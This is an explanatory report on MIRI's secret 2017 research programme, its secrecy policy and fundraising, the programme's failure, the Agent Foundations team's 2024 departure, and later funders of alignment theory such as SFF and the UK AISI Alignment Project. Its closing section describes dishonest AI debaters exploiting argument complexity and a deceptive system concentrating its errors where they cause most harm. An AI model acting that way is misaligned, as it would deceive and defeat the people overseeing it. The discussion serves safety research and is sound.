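Donors first heard about the private work in April 2017, in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*. MIRI's senior staff now thought AGI was more likely to arrive soon, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best Go professionals without any major new idea. They planned to explore some very preliminary ideas in private until at least late 2017, then reconsider whether to make any of the work public.

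The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of the work in about 2015. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described one aim as finding a new basis for optimisation, the search for whatever scores best on some measure. Gradient descent is one such search and works for a very wide range of tasks, but the neural networks it trains are hard to understand because nobody chooses what their individual numbers mean. MIRI wanted a method that people could apply just as widely but that would produce systems they could understand and align, even if it was slower or harder to use.

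MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out in a way people could inspect. Early AI programs were easy to inspect because programmers wrote their rules by hand, but Soares did not want to return to hand-written rules. The researchers also experimented with alignment problems they considered deeper than any previously studied in software.

Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong reader, argued in a sceptical comment on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) that any system able to recognise cats in photographs has to be very complicated, however it is built. Steiner thought researchers might at best divide the complexity into pieces small enough for a person to understand. MIRI may have had a good answer, but it was not going to publish the technical details, so Steiner could not find out.

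Agent foundations continued alongside the new programme, and the two had the same goal, deconfusion. Soares wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Researchers in the new programme built software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions, while those in agent foundations wrote definitions and proofs. Soares thought good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

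Soares promised recruits clear feedback, such as whether a program type-checks, meaning that its parts fit together consistently. A programmer can check this quickly, but passing the check, like having a valid proof, doesn't show that the work will make AI safer. Soares acknowledged that most outsiders would probably not find the research of practical interest. He wrote that, for the time being, people would have to recognise progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Because the research was closed, donors could see neither the arguments nor the demonstrations.

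### Nondisclosed by default

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. This "nondisclosed by default" policy applied well beyond the new programme. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so even a donor who cared only about the mathematics could have got the wrong impression from its publications.

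One reason for the policy was that alignment research might also help people build more capable AI. Soares compared MIRI's possible discoveries to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic means calculating with upper and lower limits instead of single numbers. If one plank is between 2 and 3 metres long and another between 4 and 5, their total length is between 6 and 8 metres. People can use this method to see how large their errors could be, but it doesn't speed up the calculation. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it ought to publish them widely. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two MIRI's discoveries would resemble.

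He conceded that this danger was smaller if AGI was close, because others would have less time to build on MIRI's ideas. This was in tension with another of his reasons for the policy, that MIRI was in a hurry. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want to commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. Some researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. They could also spend less time explaining their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares thought most outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the physicist Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which most scientists could do without until James Clerk Maxwell expressed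 their content in a few equations.

Soares expected the policy of withholding most results to make fundraising harder, because donors would find it harder to judge whether MIRI deserved support. He listed this among the drawbacks that had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. Generous donations in 2017 left MIRI less short of money by 2018, which helped make the policy possible.

For example, Soares wrote that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem, which concerns trust in a successor. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". In its appeal to donors that month, MIRI (2018) mentioned the forthcoming paper and called several of its other recent results relatively small in comparison. The paper is not among the major publications MIRI listed in 2019 or the highlights it listed in 2020. Donors had heard that MIRI had solved one of the central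 problems of agent foundations, but they could not ask a mathematician to check the solution.

### Objections to secrecy

Several LessWrong commenters worried about how the policy would affect other researchers. Donald Hobson pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were learning the subject from its published work. The user TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, did not want to duplicate what MIRI already knew. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building the field, but sensible for an organisation that aimed only at research progress. David Manheim agreed with Soares that avoiding dangerous subjects in public is a real burden on researchers, and had seen the same problem in biosecurity.

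Donors who funded secret research had to do so on trust, because they could not tell whether a team was making important discoveries or getting nowhere. But refusing to fund it would give researchers a reason to publish ideas that might be dangerous.

A funder can partly solve this problem by asking an expert it trusts to read the work in confidence. MIRI allowed this in 2016, when it presented the unpublished logical induction result to Dewey and Christiano. Other donors could then give some weight to Open Philanthropy's opinion. MIRI did not offer donors an outside assessment of the new programme in its 2018 or 2019 appeal.

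### Hiring and spending

MIRI had given donors numerical forecasts of its research progress and then scored itself against them. For 2016, Soares predicted modest progress (3 out of 5) on designing systems that tolerate their programmers' mistakes, and later gave MIRI a 1. On reasoning about more capable successors, he predicted a 1 and later gave a 4. Donors could read the papers and disagree with the scores. In 2017 he made such forecasts only for the public research.

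For the engineering-heavy programme, MIRI gave donors a hiring target. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, it planned to hire around ten researchers over two years, most of them software engineers. It also warned that most of the things people try in an experiment don't work. The spending forecasts below are the central estimates that MIRI gave near the end of the previous year:

| Year | Forecast spending | Later estimate of actual spending | New research staff since the end of 2017 |
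|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | about $3.5 million | 2 by late November |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | about $6 million | 8 by early December |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | slightly over $7.4 million | a ninth due in February |

The pandemic caused most of MIRI's overspending in 2020. By December 2019 MIRI had nearly reached its hiring target, and it planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Judged by hiring, the programme was going well a year before MIRI's leaders gave up on it.

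Donors kept giving to MIRI right after it announced the policy. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), 348 donors gave $951,817 in the last five weeks of 2018. The total passed MIRI's first target of $500,000 but fell short of its second, $1.2 million.

MIRI's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 towards a goal of $1 million. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists MIRI's nondisclosure policy as one of eight possible explanations for the shortfall. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI also mentioned the low price of ether, changes to US tax law and the lack of any gift over $100,000, but did not know how much each factor mattered.

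Much of the fall was in matching money. About 37 per cent of the 2018 total came from companies and wealthy donors who matched other people's gifts. Without that money, the 2018 drive raised about $600,000. The 2019 total included $45,915 in matching from Facebook's Giving Tuesday event, which leaves at most $555,000, and probably less because some employers also matched their staff's donations. Offers of matching may also have persuaded people to give more in 2018. But donors' own giving probably fell much less than the totals suggest, and secrecy was only one possible cause.

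### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

MIRI's December 2019 appeal to donors also quoted Soares on how the research was going (MIRI, 2019). He said that progress had been slower than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. As an example, he described realising that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked or arranged, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated.

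He was disappointed that he had spent so much time clearing up his own confusion, and had expected more exciting results by then. But he thought the team was on a productive track and expected such results "before too long". He did not say what they would be or give a date. He also said that years could pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. Another year without one would therefore not have shown that he was wrong.

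A year later, MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed. Soares said neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the projects. Others moved to different research or left MIRI.

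Soares had told donors that the work was slow and that he was disappointed, and nothing in the two statements suggests that he misled them in 2019. Together, the statements show that researchers can sincerely feel less confused every week while working on something they will soon abandon. Donors who could not see the research had little besides the researchers' own sense of progress to judge it by. Two months after the 2019 appeal, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its largest grant.

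Secrecy also limited what other people could learn from the failure. If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, a donor might reasonably pay a different team to try again. If the theory was wrong, the donor would have reason to avoid similar proposals and might become more doubtful about the reasoning behind agent foundations. Outsiders had never seen the theory or the software, so they could not investigate which explanation was right, and another team could have repeated the mistake without knowing it.

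MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure itself. Outsiders could not have shown that the programme had failed, and MIRI could probably have kept reporting slow progress for some time. It also held no formal fundraiser that winter, because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors. It had already received about $6.4 million that year, so it could afford to wait, though it still accepted donations. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had considered a formal fundraiser for that year, which would have been its first since 2019.

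### Whether secrecy slowed the research

MIRI's staff disagreed about whether working in private helped their research. Soares expected the policy to speed up the research considerably overall, though he acknowledged that MIRI would receive less useful criticism from outside scientists. Demski, who worked on agent foundations, concluded after leaving in 2024 that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback loops of public research. He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

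The evidence for either view is weak. Researchers at the closed retreats said they thought more freely, but did not show that they solved more problems. Demski was also reporting an impression, and nobody ran the same programme in public for comparison. MIRI's leaders lost hope in the 2017 work partly because it was moving too slowly. This fits Demski's view, but an unusually hard problem or a mistaken theory could also have caused the slow progress.

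Researchers who work in private can still correct themselves, but their donors have to wait for them to do it. MIRI's leaders decided to move away from the 2017 programme after about three years, without outside pressure. They thought a change in working arrangements had helped. During the pandemic many of the researchers lived together in quieter places, where MIRI reported shorter feedback cycles, experiments that more directly addressed their main uncertainties, and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the decision to leave the 2017 programme.

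Demski had another objection to secrecy, which applied even if it made research faster. People at MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if they got a sufficiently good result, but it was unclear to him what. He still thought some work should be secret, chiefly work on dangerous AI capabilities. He planned to write more publicly about his own research and to open more of his video calls to anyone who wanted to listen.

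## How and why MIRI gave the research up

MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations because they no longer expected it to produce significant results before somebody built a dangerously capable AI system. They decided this slowly, between late 2020 and June 2024. When they announced the decision, they did not argue that the theorems were wrong or that people could build safe AI without a theory of this kind.

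### Two years of looking for a plan

MIRI's leaders lost hope in the engineering-heavy programme in 2020 and had no other plan ready. MIRI began scaling back its alignment research at about that time. In 2021 and 2022 its leaders looked for more promising ideas, held discussions with other people working on AI risk, and published their very bleak view of the problem. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

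MIRI kept funding agent foundations on a smaller scale during these years. A staff member said in an online discussion that if an idea had even "a tiny scrap of hope" and too little money, MIRI would make sure somebody funded it, at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea had a significant amount of hope, MIRI would put everything into it, as it had with the 2017 programme. Several ideas had enough hope to be funded, but none had enough for MIRI to commit everything.

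Garrabrant and Demski continued their work on these terms. What had once been MIRI's main plan was now one long shot among several.

### What changed in 2023

OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. They already thought AGI might arrive soon, and now found it more plausible that developers could build a catastrophically dangerous system with few or no new algorithmic ideas. MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, in about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher expected it to take 52. By the median estimate, MIRI had less time left than the ten years that had passed since it made mathematics its priority.

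The public's reaction to warnings about AI pleasantly surprised MIRI. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported that it was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December Malo Bourgon, who had replaced Soares as MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to cause a doomsday scenario.

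Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, announced the strategy MIRI had adopted in 2023. Since it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, MIRI would press for an international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a wide audience, and continue some research, probably as a lower priority. Bourgon thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

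Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to halt AI development and make people smarter, for example through "uploading" (running a human mind on a computer). The smarter people could then work out how to align AI.

### A dissent from inside MIRI

The update included a dissent by someone at MIRI who thought research was still its greater strength in the medium to long term. The dissenter accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pressing for regulation, but expected more to come from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial new regulation in the next one to three years. They thought government advisers and regulators still needed strong technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, and that MIRI was unusually well placed to supply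 them.

The dissenter gave safety standards as an example. Regulators would need measurements that show whether a system is safe, and nobody had worked out how to choose them scientifically. MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop a theoretical framework for choosing them, and also hire more people to do experiments.

This proposal would have kept a substantial research effort at MIRI but given the mathematicians quite different work. MIRI adopted part of it. By April 2024 it had started a technical governance team to study how regulation could work in practice. Lisa Thiergart, who also managed MIRI's research programme, led the team. It had two members, and MIRI planned to expand it to five to eight by the end of the year.

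### The team leaves

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) came out on 14 June, about two weeks before the Agent Foundations team left. The team had lost its two most important backers when Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set it up and sponsored it within MIRI, gave up hope of results in time and turned to other priorities. MIRI praised the team for "stellar work" and for making a real attempt at one of humanity's most important challenges.

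MIRI's senior leaders considered two ways to keep a connection with the team. One was to give it a new focus, which they did not specify. The other was to make it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, meaning that MIRI would receive and administer donations for the team so that it would not need its own charity. The team would have had to rely on donations earmarked for it. The research group AI Impacts already had a similar arrangement with MIRI.

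The leaders decided against both options because they thought parting ways "made the most sense", and they gave no further explanation. Fiscal sponsorship would have required some administrative work from MIRI and might have limited its freedom to change its public image, but MIRI would not necessarily have had to spend its own money on the research.

The decision also disrupted the researchers' work. Demski wrote that taking part in the process, and later applying for grants and jobs, used up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. Several people inside and outside MIRI told him he should continue roughly the same research, so not all of MIRI's staff shared the leaders' pessimism about it.

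MIRI was hiring for its communications and governance teams in the same months and expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, so it wasn't short of money.

### Which reasons count against the mathematics

Shorter timelines were a reason to doubt only that the theory would be ready in time. MIRI's new hope in policy made policy work look like a better use of its staff and money, and would have done so even if the mathematics had been going well.

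Slow progress is more ambiguous. In late 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", at MIRI and elsewhere. Research may go slowly because the problem is hard, few people are working on it, or their approach is wrong. Only a wrong approach would count against agent foundations. MIRI's judgement also covered researchers who run experiments on trained models, so it was not evidence that the mathematicians had done worse than anyone else.

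MIRI's published reasons for giving up the research mostly lower the donor's estimate of S, the chance of finishing the theory in time, but not of N, the chance that safe AI needs the theory.

But lack of time can't be the whole explanation. MIRI continued to support some other alignment research after the team left, even though shorter timelines affected that research too. Its leaders must have thought that agent foundations was less promising than the work they kept, or at least that it had less need to be done at MIRI. They did not publish the comparison, so donors can't tell whether it was based on a specific criticism of the mathematics.

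Soares and Yudkowsky's view of human intelligence also lowers S, but for a reason that has little to do with when AGI arrives. If people are not clever enough to solve alignment, extra decades will not help much unless cleverer people appear during them. Donors who accept this should be pessimistic about agent foundations even if AGI is a long way off, and about any other alignment research that depends on present-day people solving the problem.

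### Research to use after a halt

A commenter under the June newsletter was surprised that MIRI would call for a halt to AI development and also drop this research. A halt provides extra time, but somebody has to use it to solve the problems that make AI dangerous. The commenter asked why MIRI wouldn't at least provide fiscal sponsorship for such work. Even if the plan was for a smarter generation to solve alignment, that generation would presumably want as much earlier research as possible.

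A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member personally thought the world was better off with the research. MIRI was open to other alignment projects that were promising and suited to it, including ones that would be valuable only if a halt happened. The reply confirms that the leaders doubted agent foundations in particular, but doesn't explain why.

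Another commenter thought there was little point in delaying AI by a year if nobody did useful alignment research in that year. The commenter suggested maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of useful discoveries. A slightly fuller version of the formula also counts the time that was left anyway:

total progress = (T + D) × r

T is the number of years left without a halt, D is the expected delay from policy work, and r is the progress alignment researchers make per year. In an invented example where T is nine years and r is 1, researchers make 9 units of progress if nobody works on policy. If a tenth of them move to policy and gain one extra year in expectation, the total is (9 + 1) × 0.9, which is also 9. With these numbers, the move is worthwhile only if the expected delay is more than a year.

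MIRI's decision looks better on this formula than the commenter feared. The mathematicians could continue their research after leaving MIRI, so r may have fallen very little. The formula also treats every unit of progress as equally useful, but Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that any amount of work by present-day researchers would be enough.

Some people who cared about the research came to support the separation. One commenter had written an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, arguing that the research might be critical and that AI systems might soon speed it up, but decided not to publish it after talking to the team. The researchers could raise their own money and choose their own problems, and they would no longer belong to an organisation that had lost hope in their work. Another commenter pointed out that the researchers might now get money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics,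 and that MIRI could be more controversial without harming them.

A reader of Bourgon's update on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that, under the new strategy, MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

### The first appeal since 2019

MIRI postponed a fundraiser planned for late 2024 because it had just over two years of reserves. It had spent less than expected, and its investments had done well. It did not know whether the people who had paid for alignment research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy. A reader complained that MIRI's end-of-year update gave barely any details of its work. A member of the communications team agreed, and thought it reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal.

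MIRI made that appeal in December 2025. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left. Its central estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it set a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million.

MIRI's 2026 budget assigned $2.3 million to "research", a term that donors who remembered the MIRI of 2015 could easily have misunderstood. Most of the money was for governance work, such as studying how to verify that countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI chips. MIRI also continued "a small amount" of technical alignment research.

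On the Effective Altruism Forum, a potential donor asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and its budget for the last several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the donor wrote, MIRI could still state how many hours they had taken and whether they were continuing. The donor also wanted to know which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what the past projects showed about the team's ability to carry out new ones. The donor argued that other charities with unusual and varied projects had to answer similar questions, so it was fair to ask why anyone should choose MIRI over them.

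Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI didn't publish complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try many strange things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one. He said secrecy was not the reason. He thought donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI, and that MIRI was asking for money from people willing to fund a varied set of experiments, most of which would fail.

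This is an honest description of the offer, which would have suited some of the early donors to agent foundations. But a donor who funds many unlikely projects still needs to know whether the organisation chooses them well. Sabien thought MIRI's staff were "actually pretty calibrated" when they estimated a project's chance of success. If so, he could have answered much of what the donor asked by listing those estimates and the outcomes, but he didn't.

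### Whether the bet was a good one

Sabien called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He used the same phrase for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He also thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, even though it failed.

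Sabien and the leaders could both be right. Sabien was judging whether the team had done good work that influenced other researchers, and Soares and Yudkowsky whether that work would lead to significant results in time. A donor who gave money to make AI safe should care more about whether significant results would come in time, and MIRI lost hope that the team would produce them.

Sabien's test is also easier to pass, because researchers who discuss agency can adopt a team's vocabulary and questions without getting any closer to a safe machine. However, nobody in 2015 could have known how quickly language models would improve, so a disappointing result doesn't show that the original bet was foolish.

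A critic in the same thread accused MIRI of being generally reluctant to admit mistakes. As the critic remembered it, Yudkowsky still predicted in about 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and symbols, was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI, then changed his mind without explaining why. Another commenter replied with a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky had already rejected the usual kind of symbolic AI, even on a computer the size of the Moon. In January 2026 the critic looked up the old conversations, admitted misremembering important details, and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable.

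Sabien answered that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been crucial to MIRI's argument. In Sabien's view, any system powerful enough to do what people most want would be very hard to make safe, and deep learning made this harder because developers do not understand the systems it produces. This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warnings about AI, but a much weaker one of funding the mathematics, because whether people can use a theory of how to build AI from the ground up depends heavily on the kind of AI they build.

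The dates are better evidence for the charge that MIRI dropped the research too late. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers warned that the research was unlikely to help if deep learning soon produced transformative AI, and MIRI kept the team for another eight years. Still, the delay is easy to defend if MIRI saw the team as an inexpensive long shot, as the staff member says it did.

MIRI has said less about what it learned. In comments on the June 2024 newsletter, readers asked for a post-mortem of the Agent Foundations work and of the 2013 decision to focus on technical research. MIRI explained the change of strategy in a few sentences in both its end-of-year update and its 2025 appeal, but didn't review which mathematical problems had turned out to be worth studying. One LessWrong commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI had funded probably wouldn't yield many useful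 results, but remained optimistic about other mathematical approaches. A careful post-mortem would have helped donors decide whether to share that optimism.

### New money in 2026

Donations to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser started slowly, with $514,853 arriving before Christmas Day and $1,287,584 afterwards, including $582,427 on 31 December. The full $1.6 million in matching money brought the total to about $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

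MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only if matching money is counted. Without it, the drive raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors. The 2017 drive raised $2.5 million from a similar number of donors, and without its own matching money it would still have raised more than this one. Cryptocurrency prices were high in 2017 and fell during much of the last quarter of 2025, so the comparison does not clearly show whether donors preferred the old strategy.

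The donors included 155 returning supporters, who gave 62 per cent of the money. Blake Borgeson, a major donor in 2016, was among those who gave roughly $5,000 or more. So at least some people who had funded the earlier research were also willing to fund advocacy. They may have changed their minds along with MIRI, or trusted its leaders all along and cared less about the particular plan.

Two much larger gifts followed. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to help MIRI reach its target. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures, gave $10 million, more than any of Open Philanthropy's general-support grants to MIRI up to 2020. MIRI did not state his reasons.

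Together, the appeal and these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, enough to cover more than three years at the $8 million budget. MIRI had planned to expand its communications team of about seven people during 2026, help others spread its warnings, and turn its proposals for an international halt into specific measures that politicians could adopt. It said in June that the new money would let it hire and pursue ambitious plans with much more confidence.

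## Who pays for mathematical alignment theory after MIRI

Jaan Tallinn and the British government have been two of the main funders of alignment theory since MIRI gave it up. Tallinn still supports some research close to MIRI's old subjects, while the government's funding programme gives priority to theory about methods for training real AI systems. No organisation has taken over the whole Agent Foundations team, and its former members have mostly had to raise money individually.

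### The researchers after MIRI

In the summer of 2024 Demski opened a page on Patreon, a site where people pledge monthly payments to support someone's work. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he preferred the idea of having many supporters who valued his research over regularly justifying it in grant applications. The highest tier was initially $50 a month. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of people at that tier to earn a salary (100 would provide $60,000 a year before fees). Others told him to ask for more, and someone soon signed up at a new $500 tier.

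Donors who gave this way knew whose research they were paying for, unlike MIRI's general-support donors. But few people can judge work on trust between self-modifying agents, so he had few potential supporters. It is unclear how his research or Garrabrant's is funded in 2026.

Other people set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, to try to give several former MIRI researchers a shared organisation. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on their behalf, but one organiser wrote that it received only relatively small amounts and that the researchers would probably keep applying separately. The organiser hoped somebody would start a more structured organisation, or join AFFINE and turn it into one.

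By 2026 AFFINE was training newcomers. It held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty people, with Demski, Kosoy and Ngo among the mentors. A month later its three core organisers posted a funding request, *AFFINE event prep*, on Manifund, a site where donors can fund projects directly. They wanted to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar for January. In the long run they hoped to build a hub and support several research organisations.

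Kosoy already had some support outside MIRI. Her "learning-theoretic agenda", which includes infra-Bayesianism, is an attempt to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and the AI systems we want. In mid-2024 ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, reported that its American sister project had hired her co-author Alex Appel to work on this agenda. ALTER described promising directions but no new concrete results. It was separating this work from its own, applying for money to support it, and excited about a new funding stream from ARIA, a British government research agency. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which appears to be the new home of Kosoy's research.

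### What Tallinn's money supported in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers $34.33 million in recommended grants, all from Tallinn. These are the amounts for six recipients whose work is largely theoretical:

| Recipient | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
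| AFFINE (two grants) | $244,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 |

The round assigned the six theory recipients a combined $1.71 million, or 5 per cent of its total. A broader definition of theory would give a larger share. It assigned almost as much, $1.61 million, to MIRI, which is now mainly an advocacy organisation.

Timaeus could collect $206,000 of its grant only as matching funds, at 75 cents for each dollar it raised elsewhere, so it needed about $275,000 from other donors to collect all of it. Payor received slightly more than the table shows because the Fund had already advanced him $210,000, and its rules let recipients keep an advance that exceeds the final recommendation.

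MIRI was the named recipient of half the Eisenstat grant. MIRI's leaders had decided in 2024 not to sponsor the Agent Foundations team as an independent group, but a year later MIRI was willing to accept money for at least one outside research programme.

Soares and Bourgon, two leaders of MIRI, which had just given up the theory, were also among the round's twelve recommenders. Recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn then decides how far to rely on each of them. Soares and Bourgon's group of six recommended about 4 per cent of its money for the theory recipients, slightly less than the 5.5 per cent from the group most generous to them. The Fund did not publish what each person recommended.

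The process also suits unusual research better than an average of review scores would. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed it to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. A single enthusiast may be wrong, however, which is the risk Open Philanthropy faced in 2017. The Fund published amounts without reasons, so other donors can't tell whether a recommender expected the theorems to be useful or simply trusted the researcher.

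The Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round should be similar in size. The Fund expects to distribute $20–40 million of Tallinn's money and to announce its recommendations in autumn 2026.

### Smaller funders and the case for long shots

Some donors still give the same reasons as MIRI's early supporters. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that supports researchers from many fields who study intelligent behaviour. The donor thought PIBBSS mainly supported basic research, some of which had little chance of producing useful results, but that this research might be critical if AI systems can't be trusted to help with alignment, or if AGI arrives later than the donor expected.

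The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave MIRI $50,000 in 2019, made many small grants. According to EA Funds, which ran the fund, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. It closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers had other work they considered more valuable, that other funders had since entered the field, and that unusual grants created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund.

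The outgoing manager who wrote the announcement also explained why the fund had relied largely on part-time managers who spent most of their week on research or on running organisations. Full-time grantmakers do little technical work, the manager said, so they find it hard to become confident in a promising idea that others overlook. This difficulty is directly relevant to funding theory.

The managers split the last $3.7 million or so two ways. About $2.8 million was for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Oliver Habryka. Its first round should distribute $15–25 million from funders including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The other $0.9 million was a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as a partial replacement.

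The new fund accepts that most of its grants will achieve little and that a few great successes must justify the rest. That is good for theorists, but its grants are typically below $150,000, which might pay one researcher for a year. It also aims mainly to help new organisations get started, because EA Funds expects a great deal of money from people who have grown rich through AI and thinks there are too few organisations to spend it. When the researchers left MIRI, for example, they had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so a funder willing to give them several million dollars would have had no obvious organisation to fund.

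Coefficient Giving's spending on theory is harder to estimate. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that in 2024 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and the oversight of AI systems. Transformer is a news outlet that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The estimate includes experimental work, so the amount for mathematics must have been smaller, probably much smaller.

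### The British government's reasons

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million, more than Transformer's estimate for Open Philanthropy's whole year. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back the project, so companies that build AI are paying for part of the research into whether anyone can control it.

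UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose among more than 800 applicants from 42 countries. Its staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. They shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects received between £50,000 and £1 million each. The average grant was about £450,000, more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AFFINE.

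MIRI's 2014 agenda would have had trouble meeting these criteria because it left the link to practical systems until much later, while UK AISI wants that link at the beginning. UK AISI explained in 2025 that its alignment team starts by sketching a "safety case", an argument that an AI system trained in a certain way would be safe. The team looks for gaps in the argument, restates each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field such as complexity theory, and pays specialists to solve it. Most of the specialists it wants have never worked on alignment.

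Its main example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue about a question under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. A developer who relies on debate would have to defend four claims: that the systems have learned to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the systems will behave similarly after release, and that being correct most of the time is safe enough. A mathematician can work on the second claim without studying the other three. MIRI had no such division of labour, and for years it hired only people whose research taste closely matched its own.

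Debate also shows how theory and experiment can correct each other. In experiments, a dishonest debater could sometimes produce an argument so tangled that an honest one couldn't find the flaw in any reasonable time. The number of steps the dishonest side needs grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, while the number the honest side needs may grow exponentially. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 50² = 2,500 steps for the dishonest side and 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, for the honest side. Theorists learned of this problem without waiting for a superintelligent machine, and have since designed a new version of debate to deal with it.

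UK AISI is looking for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training process will produce the desired behaviour if it has enough data, time and computing power. Like the theorems about logical induction, such proofs don't show whether a particular system has reached that behaviour yet, so the institute also wants evidence from theory and experiments that training converges.

Even a system that has converged would make some mistakes. A typical theorem guarantees correct answers in all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.001, about 1,000 out of a million answers will be wrong. Ordinary learning theory treats these errors as random, in which case most would probably do little harm. But a deceptive system could make its errors on the few questions where a wrong answer does the most damage. The institute describes this as an unsolved problem, so its programme is still a long way from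 a proof of safety.

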